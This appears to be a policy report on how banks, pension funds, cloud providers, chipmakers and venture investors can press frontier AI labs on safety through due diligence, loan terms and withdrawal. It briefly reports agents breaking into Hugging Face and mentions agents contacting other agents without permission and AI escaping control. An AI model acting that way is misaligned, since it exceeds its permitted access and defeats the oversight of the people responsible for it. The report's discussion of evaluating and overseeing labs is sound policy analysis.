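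Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific claims about safety, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. A lab might claim, for example, that its monitoring would catch an agent contacting other agents without permission. This format would make the adviser's job easier, and the bank could ask which claims had survived testing, which had failed, and which nobody had been able to test.

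The objection still holds in part, because a lab could answer every question honestly, pass every test and still build a model that behaves in a way nobody expected. Due diligence by outsiders is much better at detecting carelessness than new dangers, though detecting carelessness would have some value if labs are competing to release models quickly.

### Evaluators who need the lab's permission

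A more serious objection is that evaluators can work only on terms the labs accept. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

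METR's report on the July attack offers some support for this view. METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It knew the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its substantive conclusions. It took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments.

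OpenAI's new programme has attracted similar criticism. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

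These criticisms are a strong reason not to treat an evaluator's report as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to ignore it, particularly when the evaluator discloses what the lab withheld. For example, a bank that learns that a lab refused access to its most capable internal model can ask the lab why.

Lenders and suppliers could also strengthen the evaluators' position. At present, a lab that dislikes an evaluator's questions can end the evaluator's access and suffer little more than bad publicity. If a loan agreement required that access, our lab could lose its next $1 billion by ending it. The bank could also pay the evaluator instead of the lab doing so.

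But this would make the evaluator partly dependent on the bank, which might prefer to withhold bad findings until the lab had repaid its loan. The contract should therefore let the evaluator publish its main conclusions without the bank's approval. The bank could still waive the access requirement if the lab threatened to borrow elsewhere, so only a law could give evaluators access that didn't depend on what the lab and the bank agreed.

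## When should financiers and suppliers press a lab, and when should they leave?

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that users can easily get around the safeguards on our lab's model. The lab does not fix the weakness and refuses to let outsiders test its next model. The bank, pension fund, cloud provider and chipmaker have all asked it to reconsider, without success. Each must now decide whether to keep pressing the lab or to leave.

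### The decision rule in Principle 19

The United Nations explains in its commentary to Principle 19 how companies that are only directly linked to a harm should make this decision. A company that contributes to the harm must first stop its own contribution, whatever it decides about the rest of the relationship. If a further loan on the present terms would make our bank a contributor, it should refuse that loan even if it keeps the lab as a client.

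A company that is only linked has five questions to answer:

1. Does it have leverage over the lab? If so, it should use it.
2. If not, can it gain some? If it can't, it should consider leaving.
3. How crucial is the relationship to the company? Leaving is harder if the lab provides something essential that the company cannot reasonably get elsewhere.
4. How severe is the harm? The more severe it is, the sooner the company needs to see change before it decides whether to leave.
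5. What harm would leaving do to people's rights?

The United Nations says to weigh these factors together but gives no formula for doing so. The more complex the case, the stronger the reason to get independent expert advice.

The third question gives our four companies little excuse to stay. The cloud provider might lose its largest customer by leaving, but it would be losing revenue, not an essential supplier. It would have a better argument for staying if its own products ran on the lab's model and no other model could replace it.

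The fourth question needs some adaptation for catastrophic AI risk, because the United Nations had in mind abuses that continue over time, such as forced labour in a factory, where a buyer can watch for improvement and leave if there is none. A pandemic would not allow such a trial period. A financier or supplier should instead count the waiting time from when it learns that a lab's safeguards are weak, and look for improvement in those safeguards.

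The OECD calls leaving a last resort, but accepts it when attempts to reduce the harm have failed, when the company thinks such attempts are not feasible, or when the harm is severe enough to justify leaving without trying everything else first. But it also says staying will often be better if the company can show improvement or a realistic prospect of it.

### An escalation path

Financiers and suppliers can take several steps between questioning a lab privately and leaving. The OECD and OHCHR suggest most of the steps in the table, but we extrapolated the order and how the steps apply to our four companies.

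| Step | Bank | Pension fund | Cloud provider | Chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | To managers, then the board | To managers, then the board | To safety staff, then the board | Through the cloud provider, or directly |
| Contract conditions | Before each loan | Rarely possible | Before each contract or expansion | In sales to the cloud provider |
| Joint action | With the lab's other lenders | With other shareholders | Through an industry body | Through an industry body |
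| Public statement | If client confidentiality allows | Yes | If the contract allows | Yes |
| Refusal of new money or capacity | Yes | Only if the lab issues new shares | Yes | Yes, for new processors |
| Suspension | Of money not yet paid out | Not possible | Of training capacity | Of some updates and support |
| Exit | No renewal, or early repayment if the contract allows | Sale of the shares | End of the contract, with notice | No further sales for the lab's use |

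A bank has the most leverage over a lab before it pays out the loan. After that, its leverage depends on the rights it wrote into the loan (the previous section suggested some). If it has paid out the whole loan and the lab doesn't plan to borrow from it again, the bank can't make further finance conditional on fixing the problem. It can still raise the problem with the lab's board and, as OHCHR suggests, persuade other banks to do the same.

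The pension fund can speak and vote (a later section covers voting), but it has no service to withhold. When it sells its shares, the lab loses no money. The OECD suggests that investors who sell because a company failed to do due diligence say so publicly. The lab would hardly notice if the fund sold a 2% stake silently, but other investors might act on the fund's reasons if they knew them.

A cloud provider can act fastest, since the lab needs its servers every day. A chipmaker has influence mostly over the lab's next order. It can also restrict updates and support for processors it has already sold, but it should be selective, because withholding security updates could make it easier for criminals to steal the lab's model.

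The OECD already expects developers to responsibly stop developing and deploying a system when significant harm is imminent or severe harm is occurring. A provider that suspends a lab's training capacity in such a case is enforcing a step the lab should have taken itself. The OECD also recommends setting a high bar for restarting a suspended system and testing it extensively, ideally with outsiders involved. The provider could restore the capacity on the same conditions.

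The companies don't have to take the steps one at a time. If an evaluator finds that the model is already giving a user workable help with a pathogen, the provider should not spend a month writing letters.

### When leaving is impossible

The OECD concedes in its AI guidance that a company may be unable to leave some business relationships. Many companies now depend on AI in their ordinary work. Some stages of AI development also have only a handful of companies, such as chipmakers and developers of general-purpose AI, which customers may find difficult or impossible to do without. The OECD adds that the full implications of leaving need more research.

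It recommends that a company unable to leave report the situation internally, keep monitoring the relationship, and reconsider if circumstances change. It also says the company may benefit from explaining publicly why it is staying, how it is using its leverage, and how it will monitor the relationship.

This advice is weak on public disclosure. It allows a company to stay silent if it decides that explaining itself publicly is against its interest, but the United Nations expects any company that stays in a business relationship during an abuse to be able to demonstrate its efforts to reduce the harm.

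The concession is also narrow. It mainly helps customers, such as a hospital whose software runs on the lab's model, or a cloud provider that cannot get enough processors from anyone except our chipmaker. The chipmaker can refuse an order, and the bank can lend to somebody else. An index fund manager has more reason to say it can't leave, since the OECD suggests selling shares only if the investor's mandate allows it.

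### Microsoft's partial withdrawal

A supplier can also withdraw some services and keep providing others. Microsoft did this in 2025 when it cut off some of the services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit.

In May 2025, after earlier reporting by the *Guardian*, Microsoft said it had looked into the Israeli military's use of its products and found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud service, Azure, or its AI to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. According to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*, the *Guardian*'s sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by a law firm, Covington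 & Burling, and pointed out that its standard terms prohibited such surveillance.

The review found evidence supporting parts of the report, including records of the defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September, seven weeks after the report appeared, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. He said the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft's later *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed that the company still supplied the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation. It also said that Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms.

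Critics welcomed the decision but thought it too limited. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a letter in which six organisations asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. Human Rights Watch argued that years of reporting had given Microsoft ample reason to investigate more thoroughly before the *Guardian* did. In 2026 some of the groups complained in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* that the law firm had finished its work but Microsoft had not released the findings or answered their earlier questions. Microsoft published its summary in June, but campaigners still wanted it to cut all ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

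The summary lists five sets of improvements, including stricter checks before national security contracts and a new channel for employees' concerns. None offers anything to the people whose calls the unit allegedly recorded. This omission is consistent with the UN Guiding Principles if Microsoft was only linked to the surveillance. But IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) recounts allegations that Microsoft engineers worked directly with the unit to adapt Azure to its needs. If those allegations are true, there is a good case that Microsoft contributed to the harm and should help remedy it.

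IHRB also points out that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed staff disclosed the least. A cloud provider investigating our lab could have the same problem if it relied on the account managers who sell to the lab. It should assign the investigation to people who don't depend on the lab's business.

The case suggests that partial withdrawal is practical, at least for a cloud provider that can separate its services. A provider could refuse our lab any capacity for training while still running the lab's safety monitoring and its service for hospitals. But Microsoft could rely on a clear breach of contract, whereas our lab may have broken no rule by neglecting its safeguards.

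### What harm could leaving do?

Microsoft stopped providing a service for mass surveillance, which is worth something in itself, but its withdrawal may have done little to stop the surveillance. According to CBS News, the unit appeared to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the *Guardian*'s report, and sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment.

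Refusing can also do a company serious harm without preventing the use it objects to. In February 2026 Anthropic refused terms allowing the Pentagon "any lawful use" of its models, because it thought they would permit fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to IHRB, the US government then designated the company a supply-chain risk. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it* reports that OpenAI took up the contract Anthropic had lost.

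If our cloud provider leaves, the worst replacement would be one that asks the lab nothing about safety. The chance of such a replacement depends on what the departing company supplies. Shareholders are the easiest to replace, because every share the pension fund sells has a buyer. A lab that needs 50,000 advanced processors has far fewer alternatives, so the chipmaker can't easily claim that refusing to supply them would be futile. Even a certain replacement shows only that leaving may achieve little. To justify staying, a company also has to show that its presence does some good.

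The usual reason to stay is influence. A bank that leaves loses its right to see the evaluator's findings and to delay the next payment. If the more careful backers all left, the lab might depend entirely on people who wanted the next model as soon as possible. But influence that a company never uses is no reason to stay. Our bank should be able to name something it has obtained from the lab, such as a test that would not otherwise have happened, or explain what it expects to obtain and when.

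Leaving can also harm users. If a cloud provider switched off the lab's servers overnight, a hospital might lose a system its doctors rely on, and a person in crisis might lose access to a support service. The United Nations asks companies to take such possible effects on human rights into account. Inconvenience to people who use the model to write emails would hardly count as one. The provider could give notice so that the hospital has time to move to another model. It could still refuse new training capacity at once, because this takes nothing away from existing users.

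A lab that is short of money might also cut its safety staff before its product teams. The bank could try to prevent this by offering a smaller loan that the lab may spend only on safety work, although the lab might then move its own money from safety to training.

### How competition law limits joint pressure

A lab that isn't worried by one bank's refusal might be worried if all the large banks refused. The OECD encourages companies to build leverage together, through industry associations or investor groups, but repeatedly adds that they must comply with competition law. It applies the same condition to leaving a relationship. It doesn't explain where the legal limits are.

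A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 in a federal court in California could help clarify how competition law applies to AI. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four subscribers to AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. They rely on the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the companies coordinated mostly on 12 September. That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly responded in agreement. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

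In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety discussions, and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work could begin without one. A court would still have to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement, and whether any agreement unlawfully restrained competition.

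The limits of the plaintiffs' objection are just as relevant to a lab's backers. The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide by itself to slow down. They also accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. Their lead lawyer argues that private agreements between powerful companies are a dangerous way to control AI, so the two sides disagree more about who should manage the risk than about the risk itself.

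An antitrust exemption looked unlikely in late 2026. AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, questioned whether companies that sought both regulation and exemptions were sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether safety cooperation between competitors fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

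The lawsuit concerns agreements between competing labs, while our bank and cloud provider would be putting pressure on a customer. But banks compete with other banks and cloud providers with other cloud providers, so similar rules apply to them. The risk is greatest if competitors agree not to deal with a particular lab, or agree on a date before which no lab may release its next model. It is smaller if they support a common standard for independent testing and each company then decides for itself whether to do business with a lab that does not meet it. Banks that share a single loan have to agree on its terms anyway, so a safety condition in that loan should raise fewer problems than a pact covering all their lending. (A later section discusses what happened to the banks' alliances on climate change.)

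Some suppliers also compete with the labs they supply. If a cloud provider with its own AI models cut off a rival lab over safety, the lab could say that safety was a pretext. That accusation would be less credible if an independent evaluator had found the safety weakness and the provider applied the same test to its own models.

Competition law is therefore a good reason to take legal advice before acting jointly, but it does not prevent our bank from acting alone, whether by asking questions, attaching conditions to a loan or refusing it.

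### Does "engagement" excuse inaction?

Companies that stay in a troubled relationship usually say they are "engaging" with the other party. A critic could reply that engagement need never end. The bank writes to the lab, the lab promises to look into the matter, and the bank reports a constructive dialogue and lends the lab more money. A year later they do it again. The standards make this easier by treating exit as a last resort, and almost any company can claim a "realistic prospect" of improvement.

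The main reply is that failed engagement can change a company's responsibilities. In OHCHR's view, a bank linked to an abuse can come to contribute to it through prolonged inaction, and the bank would then owe the victims remediation. Under Principle 19, a company also has less time for engagement to work when the abuse is more severe.

This reply works well against a bank that makes only token efforts, but much less well against one that makes a serious effort and fails. If our bank raised the problem with the lab's board, brought in other lenders and hired an expert, it would have taken reasonable steps and could probably remain merely linked to the harm for years. Neither OHCHR nor the United Nations sets a time limit. Even a company with no leverage and no way to gain any only has to "consider" ending the relationship. So the critic is right that the standards never clearly require anyone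 to leave.

A company can make up for this by setting its own limit before it starts to engage. It should decide what the lab must do, by when, and what will happen if the lab does not do it. The deadlines should follow the lab's development schedule, because a year of dialogue might be reasonable with a mine that will operate for thirty years, but a lab could train and release several models in that time. Our bank and cloud provider might each tell the lab:

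- The lab must fix the weakness and have an outsider retest the model within 30 days, or it gets no new money or processors.
- An independent evaluator must be at work before training of the next model begins, or the bank stops paying out the rest of the loan and the provider suspends training capacity.
- If the lab releases the next model without independent testing, both companies will leave, with enough notice to protect users such as hospitals.

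Because of competition law, each company should choose its terms separately. It should tell the lab about them at the start, since the lab has no reason to hurry to meet a deadline it doesn't know about. A bank might still back down when the last deadline arrives, especially if the lab is profitable and other lenders are ready to step in. Telling an outside adviser or the public about the deadlines in advance would make it harder to extend them quietly.

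## Do venture capital and private investors carry out human-rights due diligence?

Surveys by Amnesty International suggest that very few venture capital firms carry out human-rights due diligence. These firms buy stakes in young private companies and aim to sell them at a profit several years later. A frontier lab usually raises money from them before it is large enough to borrow billions or list on a stock exchange. They have the same responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles as other investors, even when their stake is small.

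### What the surveys found

Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021) examined the 50 firms that had raised the most venture capital over the previous five years and three accelerators, which give start-ups short, intensive training and a small investment. Of these 53 organisations, 41 were based in the United States, six in Europe and six in China. Researchers searched their websites for human-rights policies, then wrote to their general counsels in March 2021 to ask about their due diligence, and sent a reminder two weeks later. Six organisations (11%) replied.

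Amnesty sorted the firms by whether their practices met the UN Guiding Principles, without giving them numerical scores. One firm, Atomico, potentially met them. Another eight had environmental, social and governance policies, or were developing them, but disclosed too little for Amnesty to judge. Amnesty found no evidence of human-rights due diligence at the remaining 44 (83%).

Even the better firms had gaps in their due diligence. Atomico said it had turned down investments because of human-rights risks, but it did not report publicly on the risks it had found. The accelerator 500 Startups reported that it considered how companies handled data privacy, but its screening questionnaire did not cover privacy.

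Amnesty concluded that every firm that had not shown adequate due diligence was failing in its responsibility to respect human rights. It recognised that a firm may ignore a letter and still check its investments privately. But under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should also communicate how they deal with their impacts, so a firm that keeps its checks entirely secret still falls short. The sample was not representative of the world's roughly 2,900 venture firms, though the largest are probably the best able to afford due diligence.

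A second survey, published in December 2023, concentrated on generative AI. For Amnesty International USA's *Silicon Shadows*, Amnesty's US section and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre chose the ten venture funds that had invested the most in generative AI companies and the two accelerators with the most active investments in them. They reviewed each firm's public information and then wrote to its general counsel or a senior partner. Of the 12 firms:

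- three had publicly committed to considering responsible technology when they invest
- one had made an explicit commitment to human rights
- one said it checked for human-rights issues when choosing companies, and also when choosing its own investors
- one helped the companies it owned with responsible technology, and two more were preparing to.

The summary of the results does not give the number of firms that replied, so it is unclear how many of the poor results belong to firms that did not reply. The risks it mentions are bias, loss of privacy and misinformation, so a firm could have done well in this survey without asking a lab about pathogens.

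A year later the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked large technology companies and Thrive Capital, a venture firm that was investing steadily in generative AI, about their investment procedures. None replied, according to the Centre's *Big tech remains silent about applying a human rights approach*. No comparable survey seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on due diligence predates much of the current investment in AI.

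### How much money is involved?

In its AI guidance, the OECD put venture investment in AI companies at about $147 billion in 2024, and their share of all venture capital at 56% by the third quarter of 2025. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts investment for the whole of 2025 at $258.7 billion, or 61% of all venture capital. AI companies attracted almost as much in 2021, but during a much larger boom in other start-ups.

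The totals rose again in 2026. Total venture funding reached $698 billion in the first three quarters, while the number of deals fell by 23% (Dominguez, 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*). AI companies raised $102 billion of the third quarter's $159 billion, or 64%, according to Crunchbase data cited in *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026). Crunchbase and the OECD use different data, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

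Most of this money goes into a few very large deals. In 2025, deals of more than $100 million made up about 73% of AI venture investment, and the five largest made up about a quarter. Twenty-seven companies raised at least $1 billion each in the third quarter of 2026, and together they took around a third of all venture funding. A small team could study that many companies in depth, though not thousands of start-ups.

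### Where could checks enter a funding round?

A start-up raises venture capital in stages. A seed round pays for a first product, and later rounds (Series A, B, C and so on) pay for growth. New investors usually join in each round, and a company may have more than 25 investors by the time it is sold or listed.

Suppose our lab is still private and wants to raise $500 million in its Series B round. Investors study the company, and the lead investor normally negotiates a *term sheet*, a short and mostly non-binding document that sets the price and the main rights attached to the shares. Lawyers then turn it into binding contracts, other investors join on similar terms, and the investors pay for their shares. The OECD's list of suggestions for investors in AI does not cover these stages one by one, so the checks described here are partly extrapolation.

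The best time for a check is before the term sheet, when an investor can still walk away freely. According to a survey of mostly American venture capitalists cited by Amnesty International, a firm considers roughly 100 opportunities for each investment it makes. It can therefore screen most of them only briefly, then properly examine those it seriously intends to back. For our lab, that examination would include the questions about testing and safeguards set out earlier. If the investor asks them only after the term sheet, the lab may treat new conditions as an attempt to reopen the deal.

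Investors next negotiate the investment contract, in which they commonly ask the company to confirm certain facts in writing and may obtain a veto over major decisions, such as a sale of the company. Our lead investor could ask the lab to confirm that it has disclosed all serious safety incidents. It could also withhold part of the $500 million until the next model has been independently tested. A veto over model releases would be much harder to obtain and might be unwise, since a venture investor may have more reason to hurry a release than to delay it.

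After the deal, larger investors usually have *information rights*, which entitle them to regular accounts and budgets. They could extend these rights to test results and near misses, so that they would hear about problems while the lab could still correct them. Some investors also get a board seat. A director can ask for more than the contract provides, but owes duties to the company and may not be free to share what they learn with the investor's other staff.

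Each later funding round gives investors another chance to hold a lab to its promises. Before our lab raises its Series C, new investors can ask whether it kept the safety promises it made in the Series B, and existing investors can refuse to add more money until it has. But existing investors have a reason to stay quiet, because a round at a higher price raises the value of the shares they already own.

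### Why do early investors rarely use their influence?

The OECD thinks that early investors in particular often have leverage, because they help a company shape its plans. A young lab has few backers and may have no other source of money. It is also still deciding who sits on its board and who can stop a release, and these arrangements are hard to change later. An early investor's stake shrinks as the lab issues new shares. An investor that buys 20% of the lab and never invests again will own only about 8% after four more rounds that each give new investors a fifth of the company.

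A venture firm that controls a company also has more responsibility for what the company does. As Amnesty points out, the OECD accepts that investors with significant managerial control may contribute to the harm a company causes and so owe remediation. This is more likely to apply to a venture firm that runs our lab's board than to the pension fund that owns 2%.

Small venture firms have limited money and staff for human-rights due diligence. Venture firms typically charge an annual fee of 2% of the money they manage, plus 20% of the profits. A firm that manages $200 million therefore has about $4 million a year for all its salaries, offices and lawyers, and is unlikely to employ a human-rights specialist. This excuse is less convincing for the 50 firms in Amnesty's first survey, which had raised over $164 billion in five years, an average of about $3.3 billion each. A 2% fee on that average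 would bring in more than $65 million a year.

Time is also short, because founders of a promising company can choose among investors and may prefer whoever decides first. And unlisted companies and the funds that own them generally publish much less than listed companies, so outsiders rarely learn what an investor asked before it invested. (A later section covers the laws that require due diligence and the exemptions for finance.)

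How venture firms make money may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Amnesty quotes Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, comparing the business to baseball. Out of ten attempts, he said, perhaps seven fail, two do reasonably well and, with luck, one is a huge success, and the three successes pay for the failures. Accel Partners invested $12.7 million in Facebook in 2005 and made over $9 billion when Facebook went public in 2012. A firm that turns down a lab over safety might miss an investment like that, while if the lab caused a disaster, most of the harm would fall on other people.

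Early-stage funding rounds are no longer necessarily small, however. International Business Times reports that Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded in 2024, raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that five of the eight companies that raised $3 billion or more that quarter were less than four years old. Investors in rounds of that size can pay for an independent evaluator.

### The investors behind the funds

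Venture firms mostly invest money from *limited partners*, such as pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and rich individuals, who commit it for years and let the firm choose the companies. In Vice's *Venture capitalists don't care about human rights abuses, Amnesty report shows*, Amnesty's Michael Kleinman identifies pension funds and endowments as the main way to put pressure on venture firms.

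A limited partner has little say once it has committed its money, so it needs to set conditions beforehand. It can put them in a *side letter*, an agreement that gives one investor special terms. Suppose a university is about to commit $100 million to a fund that plans to invest in frontier labs. It could require the firm to:

- adopt a human-rights policy and name a partner responsible for it
- examine any frontier lab's safety testing before investing
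- report serious incidents at the labs it owns
- let the university stay out of a particular investment.

The last of these would keep the university's own money out of a lab but would not make the lab safer, because other investors could replace it. The reporting duty would do more, since it would oblige the firm to find out what was happening at its labs. The university has the most leverage when the firm wants to raise its next fund, usually a few years later. A firm with more willing investors than it needs can still refuse the terms, and one university is easier to replace than a group of large pension funds asking for the same terms.

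Some of these institutions now also invest in labs directly. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, along with the sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar. A direct investor can't leave due diligence to a venture firm, but it can question the lab itself.

### Sovereign funds and private lenders

In October 2026 OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from investors including BlackRock and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. OpenAI had set its own valuation at about $1.4 trillion, and the round had no lead investor yet. The University of California's endowment and Thrive Capital had also held talks about joining. Two years earlier, Thrive had not answered the Resource Centre's questions.

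Without a lead investor to negotiate for the others, each investor would have to raise safety terms alone with a company that was not even bargaining over the price. But MGX was discussing a group of Emirati funds that might supply up to $10 billion, a third of the round, and OpenAI would find an investor that large much harder to ignore than a university.

MGX also owns stakes in Anthropic and xAI, so it could ask three competing labs for the same safety information and compare their answers. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a state should take extra steps to protect people from abuses by companies it owns or controls, which may include requiring those companies to do due diligence. But a government might also use a stake in a lab to seek early access to powerful models for its security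 services. A lab should therefore look into its investors too. Only one of the 12 firms in *Silicon Shadows* said it looked into its own investors.

AI developers also raise money through private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. Much of it pays for data centres. In October 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models, formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build a data-centre campus in Louisiana for about $27 billion. The venture borrowed part of the money from bond investors. The funds own 80% of the venture, and Meta rents the campus.

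Those bond investors lent to Meta's landlord, so their contracts mainly cover the rent and the buildings. They are still probably linked to any harm done by a model that Meta trains there. They know who the tenant is and what the buildings are for, so they can't use the defence available to a bank that makes a general-purpose loan. Private loans often involve only a few lenders, who could agree on safety terms more easily than thousands of public bondholders could. They might, for example, require the landlord to include a duty to report serious incidents in the lease. They would have to ask before lending, because afterwards they have little influence over a tenant that pays its rent.

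### "Nobody can foresee what a start-up will do"

Venture investors can reply that due diligence on a start-up is guesswork. Many start-ups change their product, and almost 70% of those with venture backing never give their investors a profitable sale or listing. Facebook was a website for students when Accel invested in it in 2005. In 2018 Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar, which investors could not have predicted in 2005, however much due diligence they did.

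This is a good defence for an early investor in an ordinary software company but a poor one for an investor in a frontier lab, because the labs have described the danger themselves. OpenAI's founders warned when they announced the organisation in 2015 that human-level AI could do enormous damage to society if built or used wrongly. Labs now publish frameworks that name the catastrophic risks they test for, and Anthropic has published a risk report on its own models. Investors considering OpenAI's October 2026 round had more specific warnings. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier, and the company had postponed its stock market listing, citing its focus on AI safety.

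Due diligence is about types of harm that are reasonably foreseeable, even though an investor couldn't use this evidence to predict which safeguard will fail or when. An investor that knows a lab is testing whether its models help with pathogens can ask about the results.

The reply is stronger for a new lab that has no model to test and has published nothing. But if the founders intend to build the same kind of system as their former employers, an investor can use those employers' risk reports to decide what to ask, including how much money the new lab has set aside for safety testing and who will be able to delay a release. The lab may have only plans to offer, but the investor can write them into the contract and check them before the next funding round.

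Published risk assessments could also make investors complacent. If a lab describes a danger in detail and concludes that the risk is low, investors may think they don't need to assess it themselves. Such a report shows that the danger was foreseeable, but it is weaker evidence that the lab has the danger under control, because the lab wrote it and needs the investors' money.

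## What have large investors asked of technology companies about AI?

Large investors have asked technology companies to make their boards responsible for AI, to publish principles on its use, and to report on harms such as misinformation and surveillance, but they have rarely mentioned catastrophe. Most of their requests have gone to big listed companies, because the best-known independent labs had no publicly traded shares before 2026. Alphabet's shareholders, however, already own part of a frontier lab, since its subsidiary Google develops the Gemini models.

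### What Norway's oil fund expects

NBIM, the investor in the POSCO case, published its view on AI in August 2023 in *Responsible artificial intelligence*, by Tangen and Smith Ihenacho. NBIM holds a company's board accountable for how the company develops and uses AI, and wants companies to build their approach on standards such as the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines. It also wants companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and to let trusted third parties, such as auditors or regulators, verify them.

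The document asks for additional controls on systems that could pose "particularly severe risks" to people, society or business, which is the closest it comes to addressing catastrophic risk. It also asks for effective human oversight and control. The dangers it names are to privacy, security, personal freedom and non-discrimination, along with large-scale misinformation and manipulation. It does not mention pandemics, extinction or AI systems that escape human control. Our pension fund could cite the passage on severe risks when asking a company about pathogens, but the company could equally respond by describing its privacy controls.

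NBIM, which manages Norway's wealth fund, shared its view on AI with the boards of 60 of its largest holdings, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). A fund official said boards needed to learn a lot more about AI and should at least know whether their company's use of it was high-risk.

Some American investors have been blunter, asking for Anthropic's share offering to be delayed. SOC Investment Group, which has links to the labour movement, notes on its page *Artificial Intelligence* that even the frontier labs acknowledge "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society". In October 2026 it wrote to Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, urging them to postpone the offering. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, asked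 Anthropic to pause the offering until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development. Anthropic went ahead with the offering in November.

SOC Investment Group has also filed proposals for the 2027 annual meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, asking how much revenue the companies earn from AI and how much they would need to justify their spending. These proposals concern the financial risk to investors. Anthropic has been more open about catastrophic risk than most of its potential shareholders. It warned them in its registration statement of "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

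### Investor coalitions

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) is a UN-supported network whose members commit to considering environmental, social and governance issues when they invest. It helps investors find allies on AI issues. Its database of shareholder proposals includes the PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, which sets out the case for writing AI oversight into a board committee's charter. The PRI leaves investors to vote according to their own policies.

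In 2025 the PRI gave a human-rights award to the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, whose members include the asset managers Amundi and Fidelity International (PRI, 2025). The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social and environmental performance, started the coalition in September 2022 with 33 investors and 12 civil society groups (*Augmenting Ethical AI*, 2023). By November 2025 it had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion, according to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025). That report names three harms: bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.

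The coalition's most basic request is that companies publish their AI principles. The World Benchmarking Alliance counted 19 companies that first published principles in 2024, but only nine in 2025. Overall, 38% of major technology companies publish them, according to Sustainable Investor's *Global Benchmark Highlights AI’s Human Rights Blind Spot*.

Several companies without public principles are important suppliers to the AI industry. They include Oracle, which rents out computing power, TSMC and SK Hynix, which make chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that chipmakers use. Some companies without such principles have repeatedly failed to respond to investors.

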